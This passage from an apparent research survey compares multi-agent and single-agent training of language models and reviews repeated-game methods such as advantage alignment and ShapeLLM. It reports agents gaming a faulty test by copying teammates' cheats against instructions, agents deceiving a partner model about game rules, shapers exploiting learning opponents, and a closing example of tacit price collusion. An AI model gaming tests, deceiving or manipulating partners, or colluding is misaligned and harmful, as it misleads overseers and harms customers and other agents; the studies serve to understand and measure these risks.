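The retry team's success came largely from having more tokens for reasoning. Each response was limited to 5,120 tokens, and about 60 percent of the 4B model's first attempts reached that limit. The evaluator learned to send most unfinished attempts back, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. Zhang's survey found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop, but this evaluator learned a version of it. Accuracy rose from 40 percent on first attempts to 75 percent on final answers. At the two larger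 model sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished attempt worked about as well as the trained evaluator. Raising the single agent's limit to 15,360 tokens let it outscore the 4B retry team with less than half the tokens. At 0.6B the retry team kept a real lead, although it used more tokens than any system except the planning team.

Using several agents can help even when training them together doesn't. The researchers put the model they had trained alone in every role of a planning team. On programming problems, this raised the 4B model's accuracy from 33.3 to 40.0 percent, while the planning team trained together reached 33.6 percent. Across both subjects, the model trained alone matched or beat the jointly trained teams when used in the same voting or planning arrangement.

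Zeng and colleagues trained each system only once and chose the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems, so small differences mean little. They matched the number of training steps but not the amount of computation. The multi-agent teams generated more tokens per problem during training, which should have helped them, but they did not outperform single agents. This is fairly convincing evidence that teams have no advantage when small models solve problems without tools.

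In other experiments, teams did better than single agents. MARTI's discussion and DAC's searcher and generator slightly outperformed their single-agent baselines. AT-GRPO's teams outperformed theirs by much more on puzzles, but only the teams could run code. The clearest gains come from tasks in which one agent uses another's output to do something it could not easily do alone.

### Untrained teams on equal budgets

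Researchers have matched budgets more carefully for teams without joint training. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies, mostly of such teams. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these wins disappeared when the single model could sample several answers. The teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with several samples or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may understate how well teams perform in general.

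Counting agents understates the cost of a discussion, because agents also have to read each other's messages. If $K$ agents talk for $T$ rounds, and $r$ is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the discussion costs as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

separate answers. With five agents, three rounds and $r = 0.2$, this is 15 + 8 = 23 answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate of this size between copies of Llama 3.1 8B cost about as much as 22. It scored 56.7 percent on a general knowledge and reasoning test, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1 with fewer tokens, a difference well within the noise. The debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers, so discussion can make mistakes alike even without further training.

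Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same total number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent and the best team, which used debate, averaged 38.0. With 100 tokens, the debate team averaged 37.0 percent and the single agent 29.0, but Tran and Kiela note that 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, two kinds of team scored 66.0 percent on one dataset at 500 tokens, while the single agent scored 60.0. This comparison is less reliable because the teams' repeated calls produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit.

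Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for using one agent. A team's messages derive from the original context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. This guarantees an advantage only for a model that uses its whole context perfectly. A real model may overlook a fact in a long document that a sub-agent with a short extract would find. Kimi K2.5's results suggest that such oversights matter, since letting a single agent clear its context removed most of the swarm's lead on BrowseComp.

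The size of the budget can also change the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that single agents trained over many turns lost much of their advantage over untrained ones, and sometimes did worse, when they had only a few turns. A trained team might likewise look bad on a small budget and good on a large one, so a comparison at a single budget can mislead.

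### Speed and private information

A team can be worth using for its speed even if it is no more accurate than a single agent. Three agents that each write 3,000 tokens at the same time use 9,000 tokens but take about as long as one agent writing 3,000. This is why Kimi's swarm finished wide searches much faster than a single agent. But three independent attempts at the same question can also run in parallel, so speed favors a team only when the task splits into different pieces of work. Messages between agents reduce the advantage, because an agent that needs a teammate's result has to wait for it.

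Private information is the strongest reason in principle to use several agents. If each has facts that the others lack, extra samples from one agent can't replace communication. But models don't necessarily communicate well without training. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on a choice between four candidates. Every agent received the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and two of six other facts, which favoured the right one. The agents chose correctly 18.2 percent of the time after a debate, and 1.0 percent of the time when they voted without discussion, using nearly the same number of tokens. Debate therefore helped a lot, but it still did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25 percent of the time. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6 percent of cases.

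One agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604. If the facts can go into one context, a single agent is clearly the better option. A team makes more sense when they can't, for example because different organisations hold the facts and won't release them. Joint training may then help a great deal, as it did in s3's number task, although passing on a number is much easier than weighing conflicting evidence.

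## What training within a single interaction leaves out

Agents that work for different organisations may deal with each other many times, and how one behaves today can affect how the others treat it next week. None of the methods compared above train for this, because they all end the episode when the task ends.

### The missing term

Write $x$ for a task, $\tau$ for everything the agents exchange on it, and $R_i(\tau)$ for agent $i$'s reward. Training on single interactions maximises

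$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R_i(\tau)\big]$$

This is an average over separately drawn tasks. Now suppose the same agents meet $N$ times and bring to meeting $n$ a memory $M_{n-1}$ of the earlier ones. The objective for the whole series is

$$J_{\text{series}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} \gamma^{n-1} R_i(\tau_n)\right], \qquad \tau_n \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n, M_{n-1})$$

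where $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later meetings less weight. The difference matters for credit. Under the second objective, the policy gradient weights what an agent writes in meeting $n$ by

$$G_n = R_i(\tau_n) + \underbrace{\sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma^{m-n} R_i(\tau_m)}_{\text{later meetings}}$$

minus a baseline. Under the first objective, only $R_i(\tau_n)$ remains. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, use nearly the same formula for a single agent that gets several attempts at one task, and they label the second part "cross-episode".

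Ignoring an action's effect on later interactions can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a reviewer gains 0.1 in reward by writing a hasty comment, but the writer then trusts its advice less, which lowers the reviewer's reward by 0.05 on each of the next ten problems. Without discounting, the comment changes the reviewer's total reward by 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so training on the whole series would make such comments rarer, while training on single interactions would make them more common.

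For agents to learn from how their conduct affects later meetings, they must remember earlier meetings, and training must count later rewards. If they forget everything between meetings, the result of the fifth doesn't depend on what anyone wrote in the fourth, so counting it toward the fourth adds noise to the gradient without changing its average. If they remember but training counts only the current meeting's reward, they get no credit for the later consequences of their conduct.

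A behaviour can appear even if no term in the objective rewards it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self, where defecting raises the current reward and lowers the next one. It reports that some learning algorithms cooperated although they were meant to maximise only the current reward. Language models also learn habits of cooperation and retaliation from human text. Training on single interactions may leave these habits in place, but it doesn't test whether they work.

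### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the boundary of an episode can matter. Let the agent's payoffs be:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single meeting, defecting is again the better choice, although two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators would get 3 each. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas of this kind, whether or not they reason before answering.

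Now suppose that after each meeting another follows with probability $d$, and that once the agent defects, its partner never cooperates again. An agent that always cooperates expects a total of

$$3 + 3d + 3d^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-d}$$

An agent that defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later meeting:

$$5 + d + d^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{d}{1-d}$$

Cooperating is at least as good when $3 \ge 5(1-d) + d$, which gives

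$$d \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

At $d = 0.8$, cooperating yields a total of 15 and defecting yields 9, but at $d = 0.2$, cooperating yields 3.75 and defecting yields 5.25. Training on single meetings amounts to setting $d$ to zero, no matter how often the agents will meet after deployment.

The threshold depends on the payoffs and on how the partner retaliates. Against Tit-for-Tat, for example, an agent can defect once, receive a payoff of 0 in the next meeting, and then return to mutual cooperation. Its total over those two meetings is 5 instead of $3 + 3d$, so steady cooperation does at least as well only if $d$ is at least 2/3. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the best reply to a partner that always defects is to defect, whatever the value of $d$.

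The reasoning that supports cooperation fails when players know which round is last. In that round, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens in the one before, they have no reason to cooperate in that one either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Over 20 rounds, each player gets 20 points instead of the 60 that mutual cooperation would have given. Players who doubt that their partner reasons this way may still cooperate for a while. To avoid the problem, Tewolde and colleagues use a weighted coin toss after each round to decide whether to play another.

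Most of the training described so far uses shared rewards or zero-sum games, so it involves no such dilemma. The calculation applies to mixed games, such as a negotiation between agents with different owners. The closest case is the number task in s3 when each agent had its own reward.

### What goes ungraded

Cooperating with a known partner is one of several behaviours that pay off only after the current interaction:

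- Direct reciprocity means treating partners according to how they behaved in earlier meetings, as Tit-for-Tat does.
- Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. An agent behaves well towards one partner because others will hear about it.
- Learning a partner's strengths may mean spending a few early tasks on finding out which colleague is good at what.
- Keeping a convention saves effort on later tasks. A writer and a reviewer might agree that "checked" covers the arithmetic but not the argument, and then never have to explain it again.
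- Adapting to strangers means working out from a few meetings how a new partner behaves, and adjusting to it.

Reputation would be hard to train even if training included the later rewards. An agent's action changes what others hear about it, which changes how they treat it and therefore its reward. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls the difficulty of tracing reward along this chain the influence attribution problem. Agents can also misread a stranger's record. A stranger that defected in its last game may have been exploiting a cooperative partner or punishing a defector, and to tell which, an agent needs to know what that partner had done before. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, cooperation from repeated play fell drastically when the co-players varied.

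Conventions are a less clear-cut case because training does produce some of them. The agents in s3 learned to broadcast their number once, and they keep this habit because it is in their weights. But a partner from another developer wouldn't share it, and training never rewarded the agents for agreeing on a new convention with a particular partner and keeping to it. Memory can help with this sort of adjustment. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), an agent that remembered earlier encounters raised its average social reputation score from 0.21 to 0.35 over five encounters.

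### Do language models find out who is good at what?

Learning a partner's strengths requires trying partners whose ability is still uncertain. Choi, Li and colleagues tested whether language models do this in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026). An agent had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which were right 60 and 50 percent of the time. Before each choice, it received both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one.

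A standard rule called UCB, for upper confidence bound, avoids this by giving peer $i$ the score

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the peer's success rate so far, $n_i$ the number of times the agent has picked it, and $t$ the number of rounds. Suppose that after 20 rounds, one peer has been right in 9 of 16 attempts and the other in 1 of 4. The scores are about 0.56 + 0.43 = 0.99 and 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12, so the rule gives the weaker-looking peer another chance. Four attempts are too few to write it off.

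Choi and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B different amounts of help with this rule, using peers that were right 60 and 40 percent of the time. The table shows how often it picked the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds:

| Help given to the model | Runs that ended with the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Peers' records only | 50.0% |
| Records and the UCB formula | 23.3% |
| Records and UCB scores from a calculator | 0.0% |

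With the records alone, the model did no better than it would have by picking a peer at random and never switching. It could follow the scores when it had them, but it didn't explore reliably by itself.

The same study includes a team of GPT-5 and three much weaker models answering graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions, which Choi and colleagues present as another case of committing too early. But Qwen was the most accurate of the three when they answered alone (35 percent, compared with 28 for Llama and 10 for Mistral), so GPT-5 may have chosen the best partner, though it had hardly any evidence to go on.

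Replacing the models' own choices with MACE, a selection program that adds an exploration bonus like UCB's, affected the weaker models most. Qwen's final accuracy rose from 33 to 58 percent and Llama's from 27 to 49, while Mistral's fell from 47 to 42 and GPT-5's barely changed. Better choices can therefore help agents a lot when they have a stronger model to consult. They helped much less in a team of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on mathematics problems averaged 47.8 percent with MACE and 46.9 percent with the models' own choices. Many jointly trained teams also consist of copies of one model, so their members may have little to learn about each other's strengths beyond what their roles imply.

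Remembering partners from one task to the next may also help less than we would expect, because finding the right partner helps only if the agent then makes good use of the partner's answer. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each. Only two of the passages contained useful evidence, and the same two agents held the evidence throughout. After 40 questions, some teams kept what MACE had learned about each agent and others started over. On the next 40 questions, memory raised the share of consultations that went to another agent with evidence by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points for Gemma 4 31B. The answers were not detectably better. The change in F1 was −1.3 points for Qwen (95 percent interval −3.2 to 0.6) and +0.2 for Gemma (−0.6 to 1.0).

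### Cheating that outlasts the task

An agent's behavior in one task can also cause harm later. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In most of the 17 experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

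When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after reading a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

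If the faulty test supplied the reward, the first agent to cheat would earn full marks and no penalty for the cheating that followed. Penalising the cheat itself would solve only part of the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then read them cheated too. An agent rewarded only for its own program also gains nothing by posting an honest warning, because the benefit goes to other agents. When one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody had posted a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

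Some of the cheating carried over to a new task within one continuous conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had read an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

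A fresh context removes useful knowledge about partners, but it has the advantage of also removing bad habits, unless training has already put them into the weights. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set causes lasting misconduct.

Vaid's experiments and Choi and colleagues' both used released models with fixed weights, so they don't show whether joint training makes agents better or worse at exploring their partners or resisting a bad example. They do show that effects beyond a single task can be large, and a reward that stops at the end of the task can't reflect them.

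### Where the episode ends

The limit comes from ending the episode after one interaction, not from PPO or GRPO. Treating the whole series, memories included, as one long episode restores the missing term. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with three games in a row against the same opponent. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach long-term conduct, but the later meetings have to be inside the episode, and in the methods compared above they are not.

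A longer episode also makes learning harder. Suppose a reviewer's care on the first of 20 problems raises the team's chance of success on each of the other 19 from 50 to 52 percent. That adds 0.38 correct answers on average, but the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2. To make the benefit twice as large as its standard error, a trainer would need roughly 280 series with a careful start and 280 with a careless one, or about 11,000 problems. The trainer would also have to vary the partners, or the agents would learn to work only with copies of themselves. In mixed games, the trainer would have to make the length of the series unpredictable.

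Some existing episodes already contain a short series of interactions, such as the turns that Park and colleagues call a repeated game. The poker games in SPIRAL have several rounds, and Liu and colleagues give the model the history of earlier moves, so an agent can learn to exploit an opponent's betting habits. Current methods can therefore teach some adaptation to a partner, as long as the benefit comes before the final reward. Poker can't teach agents to build trust for mutual benefit, though, because it is zero-sum.

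Training within a single interaction is enough for many tasks. If a team only solves separate mathematics problems and forgets each one, its conduct on one problem doesn't affect later ones, so training leaves out nothing that matters. But the same model can also be used for very different tasks. A model trained on one-off problems might later negotiate a company's orders with the same supplier every week, and its team training would never have rewarded it for keeping a promise from one week to the next.

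## Training agents across repeated interactions

Training on a series of interactions as one episode restores the credit for later rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on ten-round games. The agents had the earlier rounds in their context, and the credit for each move included discounted rewards from later rounds, but they still became greedy when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

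### Three repeated dilemmas

The researchers used three two-player games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the example in the previous section. The prompts call the moves A and B and never name the game, so that models can't simply recall advice about it.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values.
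- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then claims some of the coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. Both players learn the hands and claims before the next round, so lies come out.

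In Trust-and-Split, the players do best together by telling the truth and leaving all the coins to whoever values them more. Each then averages 50 points a round, compared with 27.5 if both always claim everything. A player with the losing hand gains only 5 points by claiming all ten coins, and it then loses an average of 22.5 points in every later round if its partner responds by always claiming everything. By the same reasoning as for the prisoner's dilemma, claiming all the coins with a losing hand brings no net gain if the discount factor is at least 5/27.5, or about 0.18. The training used a discount factor of 0.96.

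Agents trained with a multi-agent version of GRPO ended up with the greedy payoff in all three games, whether they started as Qwen, Llama or Gemma models. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Knowing which round was last probably doesn't explain this, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when the number of rounds was random.

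A more likely explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner's current policy as fixed. Cooperation benefits an agent only if the partner's later moves depend on the agent's own, and an untrained partner may retaliate too weakly to deter large claims. Each agent then learns to claim more, and once both claim everything, the threat of losing the other's cooperation no longer deters either of them.

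### Advantage alignment

Opponent shaping means training an agent to take account of how its behaviour changes what other agents learn. An early method, LOLA, learned Tit-for-Tat this way, but its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called advantage alignment, which changes only the advantage. In round $t$, agent 1's move receives

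$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1$$

Here $A_t^1$ is the agent's ordinary advantage and $A_t^2$ is its partner's. The sum measures how well the agent did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.9 or 0.96, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. This term gives extra credit to moves that help the partner if the earlier rounds went well for the agent, and to moves that hurt the partner if they went badly. The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose moves with high value to itself. Treating the partner well after a round that was good for the agent raises the value of whatever the partner did in that round.

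For example, take the second round of a game, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose that cooperating now gives the agent an advantage of −0.5 and its partner +2, and that defecting does the reverse. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +1 or −1, the added term has a size of 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.81:

| First round | Move now | Ordinary advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
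| Went well | Cooperate | −0.5 | +0.81 | +0.31 |
| Went well | Defect | +0.5 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Went badly | Cooperate | −0.5 | −0.81 | −1.31 |
| Went badly | Defect | +0.5 | +0.81 | +1.31 |

Ordinary training would favour defecting in both cases. With the added term, it favours cooperating after a good round and defecting after a bad one, which is close to Tit-for-Tat.

The added term's strength, $\beta$, needs careful tuning. If $\beta$ is too small, the agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

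### How the trained agents treated their partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with eight random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with partners that always cooperate, and lost only the first round to partners that always defect. The table lists the average payoff per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperative agents learned with GRPO from the sum of both players' rewards, and the greedy ones from their own rewards alone.

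| Agent | With a cooperative partner | With a greedy partner | With an advantage-aligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage-aligned | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The aligned agent loses little to a greedy partner, while the cooperative agent loses a lot. The last column matters most for repeated dealings because it shows that greed is the worst of the three ways to treat an aligned partner. New agents learned to cooperate when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against frozen aligned agents.

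The same training had a very different result against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that the researchers ran with low reasoning effort. The new agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins.

Advantage alignment is still unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds produced greedy agents. Agents playing copies of themselves had an average payoff of 41.6 across all eight seeds, but this is not typical of either group. If the two greedy agents earned the greedy payoff of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo3-7B, with the same settings ended in malformed output.

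The method also depends on training the agent against older versions of itself, which serve as the opponent in half of the games. Without them, the average payoff in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about what greedy agents earn. The trainer also needs both agents' advantages, which are easy to get when one developer trains both sides, but competing companies are unlikely to share them.

### Learning over an opponent's updates: ShapeLLM

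*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) makes the episode long enough to include the opponent's learning. In its method, ShapeLLM, two agents based on Gemma 2 2B play five games of 20 rounds each. PPO updates the opponent's weights after each game. The other agent, the shaper, keeps its weights fixed until all 100 rounds are over, and PPO then trains it on its total reward. A move in the first game can therefore get credit for how the opponent learned to play by the fifth.

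The shaper can't read the opponent's weights. Its prompt contains the last pair of moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, such as how often both players cooperated, and this count carries over from game to game. The average rewards per round after training were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
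| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. In chicken, a player who drives straight beats one who swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves. In stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, so ordinary learners usually hunted hares instead.

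The method can exploit an opponent or help it, depending on the shaper's payoffs. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected while getting its opponent to keep cooperating. The shaper promoted cooperation only after the researchers raised its own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The opponent then learned to cooperate, even though its payoffs hadn't changed and still gave it a reason to defect. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs didn't work as well, because the shaper then cooperated while its opponent defected.

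The exploitation results depend on a weak opponent. A player that always defects scores at least 1 per round in this prisoner's dilemma, and a player that tosses a coin breaks even on average in matching pennies. The opponents scored far below both figures, so they failed to find these simple defences. Perhaps they had almost stopped trying the alternative move, which would leave PPO with few examples to learn from. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games and opponents, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

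Still, the results suggest that if an agent keeps training on its interactions after deployment, a partner could steer what it learns without access to its weights.

### Adapting through context

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to a partner through its context. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that training agents to adapt this way can lead to cooperation without any special update rule. Their agents were small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, not language models, and they played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The partner was another learner in half of the games, and in the other half it followed a simple strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer the partner's behavior from the partner's moves.

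Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps and tested each one:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to find the best response to each partner during the game.
2. This makes the agent open to extortion, in which another learner cooperates just enough to make cooperating worthwhile for it and keeps most of the benefit.
3. When two agents that have learned extortion play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforces this.

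The agents learned mutual defection when the researchers removed the random strategies or told each agent who its partner was. The third step was less reliable than the others. With one of the two training algorithms, pairs of extorting agents became cooperative, but some later went back to defecting.

The mix of partners seems to matter a lot. Piche and colleagues also trained agents against varied opponents, which were older versions of the agents themselves, but without the alignment term the agents all became greedy. Older versions of one agent may be too similar for it to learn much about telling partners apart. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale to language models, which already adapt to their context without this training, but they didn't test this.

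### Learning from one attempt to the next

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn quickly from its own recent attempts. LaMer, the method behind Jiang and colleagues' cross-episode formula, gives Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which is added to the context of the next attempt. Rewards from later attempts count towards earlier ones with a discount factor of 0.6.

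The trained model gave up some success on its first attempt to gather information. On Minesweeper, it solved 44.1 percent of boards on the first attempt, compared with 52.0 percent for the best ordinary training, but 74.4 percent within three attempts, compared with 55.1 percent. Keeping only the model's reflections, without the record of its moves, raised the three-attempt rate to 80.5 percent. Training took about twice as long because the attempts have to run in sequence.

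LaMer's tasks have no partner. MAGE applies the same idea to three consecutive games against one opponent, also with Qwen3-4B. The trainer draws the opponent from a pool of fixed strategies and doesn't tell the model which one it has drawn. The reward for each game is the improvement on the previous one. If $R_n$ is the result of game $n$, the three rewards add up to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

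Only the last game counts, so the model can use the first two to find the opponent's weaknesses. (The discount of 0.6 used in training makes the cancellation incomplete.)

In Tic-Tac-Toe against a search program, MAGE succeeded 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for LaMer and 41.4 percent for the best ordinary training method. In Kuhn Poker, MAGE and ordinary training both scored 65.6 percent, and prompting alone reached 64.8 percent. Yang and colleagues say 65.6 percent is the highest possible score, so this game could hardly show a benefit.

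MAGE trains a model to work out how an opponent plays, which is only part of what repeated interactions require. Its opponents never change their strategies, so an agent that treats them badly in the first game faces no consequences in the third. Rewarding only the final game would also be a poor way to teach trust, because the agent would have no incentive to do well in earlier games.

### Inferring what the other side knows: EpiAgent

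*EpiAgent* (2026) trains a single Qwen2.5-3B model to make an explicit guess about its partner's persona before each move, then choose the move based on that guess. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiate for up to ten turns, and each has a hidden persona (patient, balanced or urgent). In the poker game, each player keeps one of four betting styles for five rounds of Kuhn Poker, and the player with more chips at the end wins.

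Training alternates between the two skills. The reward for a guess is the length-adjusted log probability that the model assigns to the partner's next message, assuming the guess is right. The trainer therefore never needs to reveal the true persona. Because the probabilities come from the model itself, they suit self-play, where the partner is the same model, but they may be less accurate for a partner from another developer.

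To check whether the guesses were useful, the researchers replaced them with random or correct ones. The average rewards against a model that had no game training were:

| Persona given to the agent | Buyer | Seller | Poker, second player | Poker, first player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The agent's own guess | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Correct | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

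The agent's own guesses were clearly better than random ones in most roles, though they made little difference to the seller.

In cross-play with five kinds of agent, EpiAgent averaged 0.32 as the seller and 0.09 as the buyer. The same model trained without explicit guesses averaged 0.25 and 0.04. The advantage in poker was about as large but less certain, because results varied more between runs. All five kinds of agent were built on Qwen2.5-3B and used the same set of personas, so the cross-play tested partners with different training or prompts but not partners with a different base model.

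### Keeping lessons from people

In the methods above, what an agent learns about a particular partner is lost when the series ends. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes HILA, a method that keeps lessons for longer. Each agent in a team can endorse an existing answer, write a new one, or ask an expert for a small penalty. GRPO trains this choice, and supervised learning trains the model to reproduce the expert's answers. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini stood in for the human expert.

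Training stored some of the expert's skill in the model's weights. Afterward, Llama-3-8B answered 82.1 percent of GSM8K questions correctly by itself, up from 72.8 percent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the agents chose to ask the expert in 5 percent of their decisions, down from 19 percent. But HILA keeps no record of the expert, so agents with two experts to choose from would have no record of which one had been more reliable.

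| Method | Model | What carries over | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage alignment | Qwen2.5-7B | Earlier moves and messages, in context | 10 rounds |
| ShapeLLM | Gemma 2 2B | Counts of past outcomes, in context; changes to the opponent's weights | 5 games of 20 rounds |
| Weis and colleagues | Recurrent network, 128 units | Earlier moves, in the network's hidden state | 100 rounds |
| LaMer | Qwen3-4B | Records of attempts and written reflections, in context | 3 attempts |
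| MAGE | Qwen3-4B | Written reflections, in context | 3 games |
| EpiAgent | Qwen2.5-3B | Earlier moves and messages, in context | 5 poker rounds or 10 bargaining turns |
| HILA | Llama-3-8B | The expert's answers, in the weights | Until later training changes them |

### Would this work outside simple games?

The dilemmas in these experiments are much clearer than real ones. The prompt states the payoffs, and each player learns exactly what the other did. Real partners have to interpret each other's conduct, such as whether a late delivery was bad faith or an accident. This uncertainty can make reciprocity fragile. If two Tit-for-Tat players are cooperating and one mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it defects in the next round. The other then retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake happens to end the cycle. None of the dilemmas above includes such mistakes,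 so we don't know whether the trained agents would recover from one.

The series of interactions are also short. A company that negotiates with a supplier every week has 52 negotiations a year, and each may run to many messages. Agents in that setting would need a summary of the relationship instead of a full transcript. ShapeLLM's counts and LaMer's reflections are simple summaries of this kind, but a count of defections leaves out the reasons for them.

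Most of the experiments involve only two players, and groups may be harder. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the advantage alignment formula for any number of agents:

$$A_t^i + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^i\Big) A_t^j$$

The sum in brackets measures how well agent $i$ has done, but not which agents were responsible. If one member of a group of ten defects and agent $i$ does worse as a result, the added term rewards moves that hurt any of the other nine, including the eight that cooperated. Agents might still learn to single out the defector, but the formula doesn't specifically encourage it.

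### Collusion

Agents that learn to sustain cooperation may harm third parties by doing so. Suppose two companies use agents to set their prices every week, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting means cutting prices, and cooperating means keeping them high, so customers pay more. Two agents with a Tit-for-Tat policy could keep prices high without communicating, because each would answer a price cut with one of its own. Piche and colleagues treat the greedy outcome as a failure, but customers would prefer it here because both companies would cut prices.

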